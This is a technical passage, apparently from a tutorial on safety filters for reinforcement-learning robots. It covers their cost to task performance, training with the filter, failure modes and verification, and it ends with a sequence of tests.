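A safety layer that allows for people running still lets the robot move at slightly below a brisk walking pace when the nearest person is 2 metres away. In a crowded hall, where someone is always half a metre ahead, the robot can only move very slowly. Planning for the worst case is therefore too cautious where the robot has to work close to people who could move much faster than they usually do. Better brakes would help. If the robot could brake at 4 m/s² instead of 2 m/s², its top speed one metre from a possible runner would rise from 0.6 to 1.1 m/s.

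Too much caution can also invite the behaviour that the safety layer guards against. Wu and colleagues observe that opponents can exploit a policy that is too conservative as well as one that is too aggressive. A delivery robot that stops for every approaching person is easy to block, and people who discover this may block it for fun or to get past first.

The engineer can keep the worst-case analysis but narrow the opponent's choices, for example by assuming that people walk at up to 1.5 m/s. That assumption becomes a condition of the guarantee, with its own limit on how often it may fail. Suppose the robot is one metre from a person and moving at 1 m/s, the highest speed this layer allows, when the person starts running towards it at 3 m/s. If the robot brakes at once, they meet after about 0.27 seconds, with the robot still moving at just under 0.5 m/s. Whether that is acceptable depends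 on the robot's weight and shape, and on how often people run where it works.

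## What the safety layer costs the task, and whether to train with it

A safety layer blocks some actions that would have earned reward. It also interferes with learning, because the robot doesn't always do what the policy proposes. Many researchers believe that hard constraints restrict exploration, distort the learning signal and leave a worse policy. If they are right, an engineer has to weigh the layer's protection against a slower or clumsier robot. The loss in performance depends mainly on how cautious the layer is and whether the policy trained with it.

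### The objection

Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, showed that a layer can spoil a policy even when the critic is right about every safe action. Suppose the corridor robot may choose any acceleration from −2 to 0 m/s². The policy prefers +2, which it values at 10 points, and the layer changes this to the nearest permitted action, 0, which is worth 2. An acceleration of −1 is worth 5, so the robot loses three points by taking the nearest safe action instead of the best one. For algorithms that simply pick the action with the highest value, Gros and his co-authors recommend searching only among the permitted actions $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$:

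$$\tilde a = \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} Q(s,a).$$

They do not estimate how much reward the usual correction loses, because that varies from problem to problem.

Oh and colleagues cite this paper and three others for the view that hard constraints limit performance. One of the others is a 2019 paper by Koller and colleagues, who combined a learned model of the robot with a planner that keeps exploration safe with high probability. The concern about exploration is that a robot confined to actions already known to be safe may never collect the data it needs to find a better way to do its task.

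The most visible cost is *chattering*, the jerky braking and releasing that the switching layer produced in the corridor. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, attribute it to controllers whose designers did not take the layer into account. The researchers measure it by how fast the executed command changes:

$$\sqrt{\sum_k \left\lVert \frac{\tilde a_k - \tilde a_{k-1}}{\Delta t} \right\rVert^2}.$$

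A corridor robot that alternates between accelerations of −2 and +2 m/s² for ten 0.1-second steps scores 120, while one that coasts scores 0, although both finish at the same speed.

### Many proposals, one action

At 1.2 metres from the wall and 2 m/s, the layer permits accelerations from −2 to 0. Proposals of +0.5, +1 and +2 all become 0, so they lead to the same next state and the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* calls this *action aliasing*. To see what it does to learning, write the executed acceleration as $\tilde a = \min(a, 0)$ and let $\theta$ be one of the actor's weights. By the chain rule, a small change in $\theta$ changes the value by

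$$\frac{dQ}{d\theta} = \frac{dQ}{d\tilde a}\cdot\frac{d\tilde a}{da}\cdot\frac{da}{d\theta}, \qquad \frac{d\tilde a}{da} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a < 0,\\ 0 & \text{if } a > 0.\end{cases}$$

Suppose again that an acceleration of −1 would be better than 0. An actor that proposes +1.5 cannot learn this from small changes, because +1.4 and +1.6 have the same effect. The middle factor is zero, so the actor's weights do not change.

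With several motors, the layer removes only part of the learning signal. For example, if a policy sets a robot's forward and sideways speeds and the layer limits forward speed to 1 m/s, a proposal of 2 m/s forward and 0.3 m/s sideways becomes 1 m/s forward and 0.3 m/s sideways. The policy can still learn to adjust its sideways speed, but small changes to the proposed forward speed have no effect. Gros and colleagues derive a matrix that removes the blocked direction from the gradient. An algorithm that omits this matrix generally computes a biased gradient and may keep raising the proposed forward speed even though the layer limits it.

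An engineer who trains with the layer can treat it as part of the environment, so that the critic learns the value of each proposal, or as the last stage of the policy, so that the critic learns the value of executed actions and the algorithm differentiates through the correction. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* proves that the best achievable value is the same in both cases. It then compares them on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and a building's energy system, with seven training runs each. Both versions used TD3, an off-policy relative of SAC whose actor outputs a single action. The first approach did clearly better on every task except the pendulum, because several runs of the second failed to converge. The paper's explanation is that an accurate critic would be completely flat over the rejected proposals, but a real network makes errors, and the resulting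 slope may still lead the actor back to the permitted range. In the second approach, the zero in the chain rule is exact and always blocks learning.

Algorithms such as PPO avoid differentiating through the layer by raising the probability of proposals that turned out better than average. Gros and colleagues prove that this gives an unbiased gradient if the algorithm uses the probability of the *proposed* action and the advantage of the *executed* one. Using the probability of the executed action would be a problem because the layer maps many proposals to exactly 0, where the executed action has no ordinary density.

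Neither analysis covers SAC. Its actor follows the critic's slope, as TD3's does, so aliasing should affect it too. But SAC also draws its actions at random, and when some fall inside the permitted range, they show which direction is better.

### Treating the layer as part of the environment

Oh and colleagues answer the objection with a theorem. They imagine a robot inside a *filtered* environment, in which every proposal passes through a perfect safety layer $\phi$ before it has any effect:

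$$p_\phi(s' \mid s,a) = p\big(s' \mid s, \phi(s,a)\big), \qquad r_\phi(s,a) = r\big(s, \phi(s,a)\big).$$

The theorem states that a policy that is optimal in this environment, run through the same layer in use, earns as much as the best policy that never fails. The proof has six steps:

1. From a state outside the viability kernel, no policy can avoid failure with probability one. A policy that never fails must therefore use only actions in $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$, those after which every possible next state is in the kernel.
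2. The filtered robot never leaves the kernel. This assumes that every run starts in the kernel and that the layer never passes an unsafe action.
3. The robot and the layer together form an ordinary MDP, provided that the robot's dynamics, the reward and the layer do not change over time and the rewards are bounded. An algorithm that converges on such MDPs therefore converges here too, if its other conditions, such as sufficient exploration, still hold.
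4. The layer outputs only actions in $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$, and it leaves each of these unchanged when the policy proposes it. Choosing the best proposal is then the same as choosing the best safe action. For any estimate $V$ of future value,

$$\max_{a}\Big\{ r\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s,\phi(s,a)\big]\Big\} = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s,a\big]\Big\}.$$

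5. The two sides are the Bellman equations of the filtered problem and the original safe problem. With $\gamma < 1$ and bounded rewards, each has exactly one solution, so the best achievable values are equal.
6. If the engineer keeps the same layer in use, the robot carries out the same actions as in training and earns the same reward. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in training is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy.

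In principle, this rules out aliasing as a reason for a worse final policy. The proposals that all become 0 are duplicates, and they do not make any safe action unavailable, though they may make the best action harder to find.

The proof also means that the objection by Gros and colleagues applies to fewer cases. In their corridor-like example, the learner goes wrong because it chooses the action with the highest estimated value without accounting for how the layer will change it. If the critic had learned the value of proposals with the layer in place, it would have rated +2 at 2 points and −1 at 5, and the policy would have proposed −1.

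### Costs that remain

The theorem compares the filtered robot with the best *safe* policy, and a robot allowed to take risks can score higher. A perfect layer would block the robot's one-point shortcut across the wet floor every time. The safety requirement causes this loss, so any other method that met the requirement would lose the point too.

An over-cautious layer reduces task performance more than the safety requirement itself does, because step 4 fails when the layer blocks some safe actions. Suppose the corridor robot starts from rest 4 metres from the wall and must stop next to it as soon as possible. If it accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s², the trip takes 2.8 seconds. If the layer assumes a wet floor that allows braking at only 1 m/s², the robot has to start slowing down earlier, and the trip takes 3.5 seconds. On a dry floor, that caution adds 22% to the time of every trip. Training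 cannot recover this time, because the layer restricts every policy to actions that would still let the robot stop on a wet floor.

The theorem also doesn't address how long learning takes, and it gives the algorithm no new guarantees. SAC's convergence proof still covers only the idealised version of the algorithm.

With SAC, the entropy bonus creates another gap because it rewards randomness in the proposed actions, not the executed ones. If all the permitted accelerations at 1.2 metres were equally good, the best SAC policy would spread its proposals evenly from −2 to +2. The layer would change half of them to exactly 0, the only permitted action that takes the robot to the edge of the kernel. The effect shrinks as the temperature falls, but deploying the mean action does not remove it here, because the mean of these proposals is also 0.

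Finally, the proof does not cover a layer added after training. A robot might learn to drive to its goal through a doorway so narrow that the layer blocks it. With the layer on, the robot drives up to the doorway and stops, although a detour of a few metres would have brought it to its goal. A policy trained with the layer would have learned the detour. In the asymmetric version of the touchdown game, adding a layer after training also lowered the win rates of three of the four policies.

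### A simulated car with two kinds of layer

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated car from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point inside a square wall without hitting any of four pillars. In the Circle task, it earned reward for driving fast along a circle, and crossing the surrounding wall was a violation. They trained the task policies with SAC and ran each experiment with five random seeds.

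Both layers used a fallback policy and a safety value that the researchers had learned beforehand in simulation. One layer checked the learned value. The other used rollouts of up to 100 steps, which had to bring the car almost to a standstill. For comparison, the researchers trained plain SAC, with runs that ended at the first violation, and CPO, the method that puts a cost budget inside each update. They compared all four methods after 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle:

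| Method | Violations while the task policy trained | Return on Goal | Return on Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with rollout layer | None | About equal to plain SAC | Highest |
| SAC with value layer | Some, but fewer than plain SAC or CPO | About equal to plain SAC | About equal to plain SAC |
| Plain SAC | Most on Circle | As above | Below the rollout layer |
| CPO | Most on Goal | Much lower | Very low |

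CPO needed far more training. When trained longer, it matched the others on Goal, but on Circle it reached only the level of plain SAC, below the rollout layer.

These results count strongly against the claim that a layer must hinder learning. On Circle, the rollout layer also made learning faster. Oh and colleagues suggest that this is because an unprotected car driving fast near the circle often hits the wall, while the layer kept the training data focused on useful driving. The layer had less to improve on Goal, where the shortest path often avoids the obstacles anyway. The theorem cannot explain the higher return on Circle, because a layer adds no new actions. Plain SAC must have settled on a policy worse than the best one available to it.

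The experiments do not test the theorem's exact claim, since neither layer was perfect. The researchers also chose the value layer's threshold by trying several and keeping the one with the best return and the fewest violations. The table's violation counts, including the zero, leave out the safety policy's training, which took two million steps, 20 times the budget for Goal. Violations during that training are harmless in a simulator, but an engineer without one would have to get the safety policy some other way.

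### Training with the layer and penalising corrections

An engineer who adds the layer only after training can keep an existing policy without retraining it, but the policy may then propose actions that the layer rejects much of the time. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues show this on a real Crazyflie, a small four-rotor drone that had to follow a path inside fixed limits. With a PPO policy trained without the layer, the drone followed the path poorly once the layer was on. With a policy trained with the layer and a penalty on corrections, it flew more smoothly and stayed closer to the path. Their layer plans a short safe trajectory at each step, but they argue that the same changes to training suit any kind of layer.

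The simplest change is to pass every training action through the layer. The engineer then has to decide which action to store. If the policy proposes +2 and the robot carries out 0, an on-policy algorithm such as PPO must record +2 together with the result. An off-policy algorithm such as SAC can record either action. If it records only executed actions, the critic has no training data on rejected ones. It may by chance assign them high values, and the actor will then keep proposing them.

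Training can also start every run in a state that the layer can protect. The corridor robot, for example, should not start 0.8 metres from the wall at 2 m/s. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues draw a random starting state, check whether the layer can find a safe plan from there, and draw again if it can't. Together with filtered actions, this prevents violations during training as long as the layer's model holds.

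The engineer can also subtract a penalty for each correction:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,\tilde a) - w\,\lVert a - \tilde a \rVert^2.$$

The squared penalty restores the signal that aliasing removes. At 1.2 metres, a proposal of +1.5 now loses $2.25w$ points and a proposal of +1 loses only $w$, so the actor learns to propose actions closer to the permitted range. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that this penalty worked best in their experiments. A fixed penalty for every correction would penalise a proposal of +0.1 as much as one of +2.

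Unlike a collision penalty, this penalty need not conflict with the task. If a policy proposed the actions that the layer would otherwise have substituted, the robot would move exactly as before and incur no penalty, so the best achievable reward is unchanged. But a stochastic policy cannot do this perfectly. If the best action lies exactly on the limit and the policy draws its proposals from a normal distribution around it with a standard deviation of 0.2, the layer corrects half of them, and the average penalty is $0.02w$ per step. The policy can reduce this penalty by staying away from the limit, even where acting at the limit would be better for the task.

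*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* reports results that fit this account. With A2C, an on-policy algorithm with a random policy, the penalty greatly improved performance on the pendulum and the quadrotor, whose best actions usually lie well inside the safe range. It slightly worsened performance on the navigation task, where the best safe action usually lies on the limit. With TD3, training a separate critic on the penalties alone made the penalty work when the layer is part of the policy. On each task, either this version or a simpler one that penalises only the present correction did at least as well as treating the layer as part of the environment, but differentiating through the layer took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. For most robots, it is therefore sensible to try treating the layer as part of the environment first, with a modest penalty.

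### Fine-tuning a humanoid for its layer

Retraining a humanoid robot's policy from scratch takes a lot of computation, because the policy may have learned from a large collection of human movements. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (Mohnot, Helten and colleagues, 2026) instead adapts two existing policies, TWIST2 and SONIC, to a safety layer built from control barrier functions. Each policy makes the robot copy a prescribed movement, and the layer keeps parts of the robot's body away from obstacles. Neither policy originally received any information about those obstacles.

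The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that the policy sees the whole state, including everything the layer uses. If a ball may be to the left or right of the robot's hand and the policy cannot see it, training with the layer cannot teach the policy which way to move before the first correction. Mohnot and colleagues therefore give the policy a short description of the nearest constraint, which the layer has already calculated: the barrier function, its rate of change, the direction in which an action would relieve the constraint, and the margin left. For the corridor robot with $k = 5$, the last two would give the policy its limit at 1.2 metres, an acceleration of at most −1 m/s². In simpler tests with spherical obstacles, providing only the direction or only the margin worked no better than providing no information about the constraint, but providing both greatly reduced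 violations.

The CoFiT method also gives the policy a record of recent corrections and penalises the size of a correction, proposals that break the barrier condition, and slack, which is how far the layer relaxes a limit. The penalty on slack matters because a very unsafe proposal may lead the layer to relax a limit instead of making a larger correction. All the new connections in the network start with a weight of zero, so the robot initially moves just as it did before fine-tuning.

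The researchers compared five kinds of further training in simulated household scenes, in which obstacles could block the prescribed movement. The layer was on in every test. The table gives the share of time in violation and the average error in following the movement, over three training runs:

| Further training | TWIST2: violation | TWIST2: error | SONIC: violation | SONIC: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
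| Without the layer | 23.8% | 4.1 cm | 20.5% | 7.1 cm |
| With the layer | 19.3% | 3.8 cm | 14.2% | 12.6 cm |
| With the layer and penalties | 15.5% | 5.5 cm | 13.4% | 13.6 cm |
| With the layer and constraint information | 5.0% | 3.5 cm | 12.4% | 12.5 cm |
| CoFiT | 1.7% | 4.3 cm | 11.3% | 13.1 cm |

For TWIST2, information about the constraint helped far more than penalties did and also slightly improved tracking. Penalties reduced violations further but made tracking worse. Training with the layer alone reduced violations more for SONIC than for TWIST2, but adding constraint information and penalties then helped much less. Most of SONIC's loss in accuracy appeared when it began training with the layer. Mohnot and colleagues suspect this is partly because SONIC receives no feedback about its position in the room, but they did not test that explanation.

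The violations show that this layer is far from perfect. It can use slack to relax its constraints, and its model of the robot is only approximate. With a perfect layer, the choice of task policy would affect only performance, but here training the policy with the layer also improved safety, reducing the time in violation from 24% to 2%.

On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, the researchers had both policies, TWIST2 and SONIC, reach towards a basketball that was in the way. Each policy did this ten times with CoFiT and ten times after further training without the layer. The layer was on in every trial and kept a buffer of about 4 centimetres around the ball. Without CoFiT, TWIST2 thrashed so violently in five of the ten trials that an operator had to stop the robot. With CoFiT, it completed all ten, and its time in violation fell from 47% to 8%. SONIC completed every trial either way. CoFiT reduced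 its time in violation from 7.6% to 5.2%, but its tracking error rose from 5.5 to 12.2 centimetres. If the robot's work depends on placing its hands accurately, an engineer could reasonably decide that such a small reduction in violations was not worth the lost accuracy.

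## How safety layers fail and how to check one

A safety layer is worth adding only if it is more dependable than the policy it corrects, and a poor layer can make a robot less safe. Yin and colleagues tested a conventional predictive layer on a simulated cart that had to balance a pole while following a moving reference. When the controller's commands were strongly biased, the cart broke its limits in 23% of steps without the layer and in 68% with it. They blame the layer's short planning horizon. The layer's linear model may also have contributed, because the simulated cart was nonlinear. A tester can look for such failures by following the order in which a layer works, starting with its model and sensors.

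### A wrong model or disturbance bound

If the floor has less grip than the model assumes, the layer approves actions it should reject. When this happens, the margin repeatedly turns out smaller than the layer predicted. Suppose the corridor robot can brake at only 1.5 m/s² and the model assumes 2. After braking from 2 m/s for a tenth of a second, the robot is moving at 1.85 m/s instead of the predicted 1.8. A tester can detect this difference on open floor, long before it leads to a collision.

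The usual remedy is to measure the prediction errors and add them to the required margin. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, do this for controllers trained with SAC. They fit a linear model to the state and some extra features calculated from it, then compare its predictions with data kept out of the fitting. The layer requires the predicted barrier value $\hat h(s')$ to satisfy

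$$\hat h(s') \ge \rho\, h(s) + b,$$

where the buffer $b$ is an error that most of the predictions stay below. If 99% of the corridor robot's errors are below 2 centimetres, $b$ is 0.02 metres. The other 1% still amounts to about one step in every 100-step run, so a tester should look at the largest errors too. The data should also come from the policy that the robot will use, because another policy may visit states where the model is worse.

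The size of the buffer is an early sign of whether the layer can work. On a cart with a pole, Kushwaha and Biron's controller had no violations and earned at least as much reward as SAC without a layer. On two simulated walking robots with speed limits, the buffer was large, the layer often had to relax its limit, and it reduced violations only in some settings. Sue and colleagues had a similar problem with a soft silicone limb that had to stay within 30 degrees of vertical. Their best model had a typical error of about 15 degrees. To keep the real limb within its limit, they had to raise the layer's threshold to 90, from a theoretical value of 0, which made the layer very cautious.

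Sometimes no bound on the disturbance exists. Engineers often describe noise with a normal distribution, which allows a disturbance of any size, however rarely. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, point out that a large enough disturbance will eventually force the system out of any bounded safe set. No state is then safe with certainty for ever, and the requirement needs a time limit and a probability. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, prove that if the barrier condition holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ at each step, the robot stays in the safe set for $H$ steps with probability at least

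$$(1-\delta)^H.$$

An eight-hour day at ten steps a second has 288,000 steps. If $\delta$ is one in a million, the formula guarantees only a 75% chance of staying in the set all day. A 99% chance requires $\delta$ to be about one in 29 million.

Such a small probability depends on the most extreme disturbances, which engineers usually know least about. If they know only the mean and variance, one condition in the same paper requires the average margin to exceed the limit by $\sqrt{(1-\delta)/\delta}$ standard deviations, here about 5,350. With a standard deviation of one millimetre, that is 5.4 metres, compared with 5.4 millimetres if the noise were exactly normal. A tester should therefore ask what evidence supports the assumed distribution.

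### Obstacles and errors in sensing

A laser scanner may fail to detect a glass door because the beam passes through the glass. The safety layer then calculates that the robot has enough clearance and approves every action until the robot hits the door. The log shows no interventions even though the layer failed, so a low number of interventions is poor evidence of safety. A second sensor that works on a different principle can detect the door, and a speed limit can reduce the harm if both sensors miss it.

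Small errors matter when the robot is near the edge of its safe set. Suppose the sensors report a distance of 1.2 metres and a speed of 2 m/s, but the robot is really 1.15 metres from the wall and moving at 2.1 m/s. The exact check described earlier permits an acceleration of 0. A tenth of a second later, the robot is 0.94 metres from the wall and needs

$$\frac{2.1^2}{4} \approx 1.10 \text{ metres}$$

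to stop. Even with full braking from then on, it hits the wall at about 0.8 m/s. The error in distance causes 5 centimetres of the shortfall, and the error in speed causes 11. The remedy is to check the worst state that fits the readings. A layer that allowed for these errors would have required braking of at least 1.5 m/s² straight away.

### Delay and the time between checks

*Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) lists three sources of delay: calculating a command, sending it and carrying it out. A tester can measure the total as the time between a braking command and the first drop in speed. In the paper's method, the safety layer checks the state the robot will have reached when the command takes effect. It predicts that state from the commands already on their way and treats any prediction error as another disturbance.

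The robot can also fail between two checks that it passes. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) warns that layers which evaluate constraints only at fixed instants allow violations in between. For example, if checks run every 0.1 seconds, a robot arm moving at 2 m/s travels 20 centimetres between them. It can hit a 5-centimetre post after one check and be clear on the other side by the next, so the log shows a positive margin at both. The engineer can check the arm's whole path instead of its end points, add a buffer for the motion between checks, or check more often near obstacles.

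### No permitted action

Suppose a push leaves the corridor robot 0.9 metres from the wall at 2 m/s. It needs a metre to stop, so $h = -0.1$, and the barrier condition with $k = 10$ requires an acceleration of −3 m/s². The brakes can provide only −2 m/s². As Derajić notes, the quadratic program then has no solution and returns no action. Unless the engineer has specified a fallback, such as full braking, the software might repeat the last command or send the policy's unsafe proposal to the motors.

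Many designs avoid this by adding slack, as the multi-agent layer did. With one barrier function, the layer can relax the barrier condition to $\dot h \ge -kh - \varepsilon$ and minimise $(a - a_{\text{task}})^2 + \kappa\,\varepsilon^2$ within the motor limits. This program always has a solution, but the hard constraint has become a penalty again. Derajić points out that a squared penalty generally leaves some slack at any finite weight, even when a permitted action exists. For the robot at 1.2 metres and 2 m/s with $k = 5$, the highest permitted acceleration is −1 m/s². If the policy proposes +2, the layer returns −0.73 with $\kappa = 10$ and −0.97 with $\kappa = 100$. Both break the limit, although the robot could have braked hard enough to meet it. An exact penalty, which is proportional to the slack itself, would give −1 here if its weight exceeded 6 per unit of slack.

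Positive slack therefore does not prove that the robot had run out of safe actions, but the layer's guarantee applies only while the slack is zero. Kushwaha and Biron treat slack as a diagnostic, not a certificate of safety. Accounting for the motor limits when designing the barrier can reduce the slack needed. *V-OCBF* (2025), which learns a barrier from recorded data in this way, reports slack close to zero throughout its experiments. For robots with a linear model, Mousavi and colleagues can calculate in advance the region where some action satisfies both the safety condition and the motor limits.

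A solver can also fail when a permitted action exists. With one linear safety condition and separate limits for each motor, a permitted action exists only if the condition is met when every motor is set to whichever of its limits helps most. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) gives an exact condition and a solution method for this case. For $n$ motor commands, the method needs at most $2n$ steps of its main search. With a careful check of rounding errors, the software can report whether it found a safe command, proved that none exists, or could not determine either.

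### Constraints that conflict

Now suppose another robot follows closely behind. The first robot must brake at 2 m/s² to avoid the wall, but at no more than 1 m/s² to avoid being hit from behind. It can meet either limit alone but not both. A tester can recognise this failure by solving the program again with each constraint removed in turn.

The engineer has to decide beforehand which limit to relax. *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming* (2026), on robots in physical contact with people, describes slack as suitable for constraints that tolerate a small violation, such as limits on power and kinetic energy, whose exact values are hard to define. Other constraints can stay strict. In the corridor, the choice may determine whether the robot hits a wall or a person walking behind it, so it should not be an accidental result of a numerical weight.

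Some designs reduce the number of conflicts between constraints. *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025) merges the constraints from hundreds of obstacles into one and adds another for the drone's attitude and thrust. The paper states that the drone can satisfy both except in a set of states with zero volume. A real drone can still come close to these states, so the region around them deserves extra tests.

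### A layer that stops the robot

A safety layer can stop a robot permanently, as at the narrow doorway described earlier. The policy keeps proposing to drive forward, and the layer reduces the forward speed to zero each time. *Stability Analysis in Multi-Constraint Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) studies such resting points at the edge of the safe set, which a layer can create even when the original controller would have reached the goal. The log shows no violations, zero speed and a large, constant correction. Tests therefore need to count completed tasks as well as violations.

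Sue and colleagues acknowledge that keeping their safety policy independent of the task policy may cause deadlocks when the two conflict strongly. If the task policy has not trained with the safety layer, a planner that finds a detour can resolve the deadlock.

Too many safety buffers can have the same effect. A robot 60 centimetres wide can pass through an 80-centimetre doorway with a buffer of 9 centimetres on each side, but not with 11. If the buffer covers a real sensing error, the engineer should improve the sensor before shrinking the buffer.

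### Shield-Loco and hazards without a simple distance

A safety layer works best with a number that falls steadily as danger approaches, but such a number is hard to find for spilling soup or startling a passer-by. Engineers can sometimes use a measurable substitute, such as a limit on how far a tray may tilt, but in other cases they have only a test for whether the unwanted event has happened. If harm occurs while the calculated margin is still positive, that is a sign that the number was poorly chosen.

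*Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) uses two kinds of measure to keep a four-legged robot off objects on the floor. It calculates the distance from each foot to each obstacle, but for contact by the body as a whole it uses a yes-or-no signal from a physics simulator. The safety layer changes where the robot plans to put its feet, and an unchanged policy trained by reinforcement learning then turns those foot positions into joint commands.

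The layer first simulates the next five planned footsteps. If it predicts no violation, it leaves the plan alone. Otherwise, it tries 512 variations, simulates each one, forms an average weighted towards the best, and repeats this three times. The original problem requires every step to satisfy the safety constraints. The problem that the layer solves instead maximises

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\Big(r_t - p_t - M\,I_t\Big) + \gamma^H V(s_H),$$

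where $p_t$ grows as a foot comes too close to an obstacle, $I_t$ is 1 if any part of the robot touches one, $M$ is a large penalty, and $V$ is a learned estimate of later reward. The hard constraints have become penalties. The layer also moves each planned foot position to a place clear of the obstacles, because penalties alone do not guarantee a safe plan. It repeats this correction on the final plan, since averaging safe plans can produce an unsafe one. These corrections apply to the planned positions, and the real feet may land elsewhere or hit something on the way.

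Shirwatkar and colleagues assume that their safety layer, Shield-Loco, receives the position and shape of every obstacle, which they model as a simple solid such as a box or cylinder. In simulation, this information was perfect. They also tested two layers that treated the robot as a simple wheeled vehicle, one using a barrier function and the other a safety value. Both substantially reduced planned violations, but the robot touched obstacles more often with them than with Shield-Loco.

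More calculation did not always make the robot safer. The table gives average results over ten repetitions for the version that ran searches at several temperatures in parallel:

| Rounds of search | Calculation time | Planned violations | Time steps in contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 ms | 12.8 | 29.5 |
| 3 | 259 ms | 9.1 | 28.6 |
| 6 | 639 ms | 6.5 | 45.8 |

With six rounds, the plans were better but out of date by the time the robot used them, because the policy runs 50 times a second and made about 32 decisions during each calculation. Even with three rounds, actual contacts far outnumbered planned violations. Shirwatkar and colleagues attribute most of these contacts to legs swinging between footholds and to extra steps by the policy. A tester who looked only at the plans would have missed both problems.

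A real Unitree Go2 completed every run among small objects, a large box and some poles. An external computer, connected by cable, did the planning. The results support using the layer to reduce contact with household objects, but its designers do not claim that it guarantees safety, and it would not meet a requirement that the robot never touch a person.

### What verification can recover

Learned safety layers can also fail because they are trained on a limited sample of states to reduce average error, while safety depends on the worst error near the edge of the safe set. If the true margin is −2 centimetres and the network estimates +1, a 3-centimetre error leads the layer to allow an unsafe action. Testing a sample of states cannot rule out such errors. A proof that the network is never wrong by more than 5 centimetres would restore the guarantee, because the layer could then require an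 estimated margin of at least 5 centimetres.

Yin and colleagues make verification easier by choosing a simpler structure than an ordinary network. Their layer solves a quadratic program whose constraints it has learned with PPO, instead of deriving them from a model of the robot. After training, they check it against linear dynamics, $s' = As + Ba$, and a safe set bounded by flat surfaces, $Gs \le c$. The layer $\phi$ keeps the system in that set if

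$$\max_{Gs \le c,\; a}\; \max_i\; \big[G\big(As + B\,\phi(s,a)\big) - c\big]_i \;\le\; 0.$$

The formula defines a search for the worst violation after one step, from any state in the set and for any proposed action. If there is none, the same argument applies at every later step. To make the search possible, Yin and colleagues replace $\phi$ with the equations that its best solution must satisfy. The resulting problem is still hard to solve exactly, so they calculate an upper limit on the worst violation. A limit of zero or less proves the layer safe. If the limit is positive, the result is inconclusive, because it may overestimate the worst violation.

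The check needs $A$ and $B$, even though training needs no model. The proof does not cover disturbances, which the researchers leave to future work. It also assumes that the solver reaches the exact solution, whereas the trained layer normally stops after a small fixed number of rounds, such as ten. The search would miss any state in which the quadratic program has no solution, so a tester should check separately that a solution always exists.

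The researchers also tested the layer in simulation, with 100 runs for each setting. The table gives the share of steps that broke a limit at the highest noise levels in the tasks of holding a fixed position or level:

| System | No layer | Model-based layer | Ordinary learned network | Learned quadratic program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 81.3% | Solver failed | 17.7% | 0% |
| Cart with a pole | 85.3% | Solver failed | 9.6% | 0% |
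| Four water tanks | 49.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The theorem can apply to the double integrator, a simple model of position and speed much like the corridor robot, and to the linear model of the tanks. It can't apply to the simulated cart, whose dynamics were nonlinear. For the cart, the evidence is that no violations occurred in the tests. Even 100 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3% per run, at 95% confidence.

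### A test sequence

The tests below start with calculations and move on to trials on the robot. A tester should try the dangerous tests first in simulation and then against a soft obstacle.

1. **Check the safe set offline.** For the corridor robot, a grid with steps of 1 centimetre and 0.02 m/s has about 40,000 states up to 4 metres and 2 m/s. For each state in the safe set, calculate whether the layer has a permitted action and whether the robot stays in the set afterwards. Use the weakest grip, longest delay and largest sensing errors in the specification, and add a buffer for states between the grid points. Larger robots need a certificate like the one above, or a search for failures near the edge of the set, which can find errors but cannot prove that none remain.

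2. **Inject unsafe commands.** Replace the task policy with constant full acceleration, random commands, rapid switching between extremes, and a policy trained to cause failures. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 fails, the robot needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. At ten seconds each, they take a little over eight hours. The result covers only commands and conditions like those in the test.

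3. **Create sensor faults.** Freeze the distance reading at 1.2 metres while the robot moves at 2 m/s. A layer that accepts the reading will keep allowing it to coast, and the robot will hit the wall in 0.6 seconds. The layer should instead brake when a reading is too old or disagrees with the motion of the wheels. Then add offsets, missing readings and delays, and increase each until the layer fails. The point of failure should lie beyond the limit in the specification.

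4. **Study the intervention log.** At every step, record the proposed and executed actions, the predicted and measured margins, the slack and the calculation time. *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* colours the drone's path by the size of the correction, which makes it easy to see where the layer acts. Frequent corrections on open floor suggest false obstacles or too much caution. No corrections when an unsafe policy approaches a wall suggest that the layer has missed the wall or is not working.

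5. **Count the steps with no permitted action.** Keep this count separate from solver failures and from steps with slack, and record it before the layer relaxes any limit. For a hard constraint, the count should be zero under the stated conditions. A single such step means that the robot has left the safe set or that the set was wrong. At ten checks a second, an event that occurs once in a million steps appears about every 28 hours, so the robot should keep counting after the tests end.

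## Deciding whether the layer can be left out at run time

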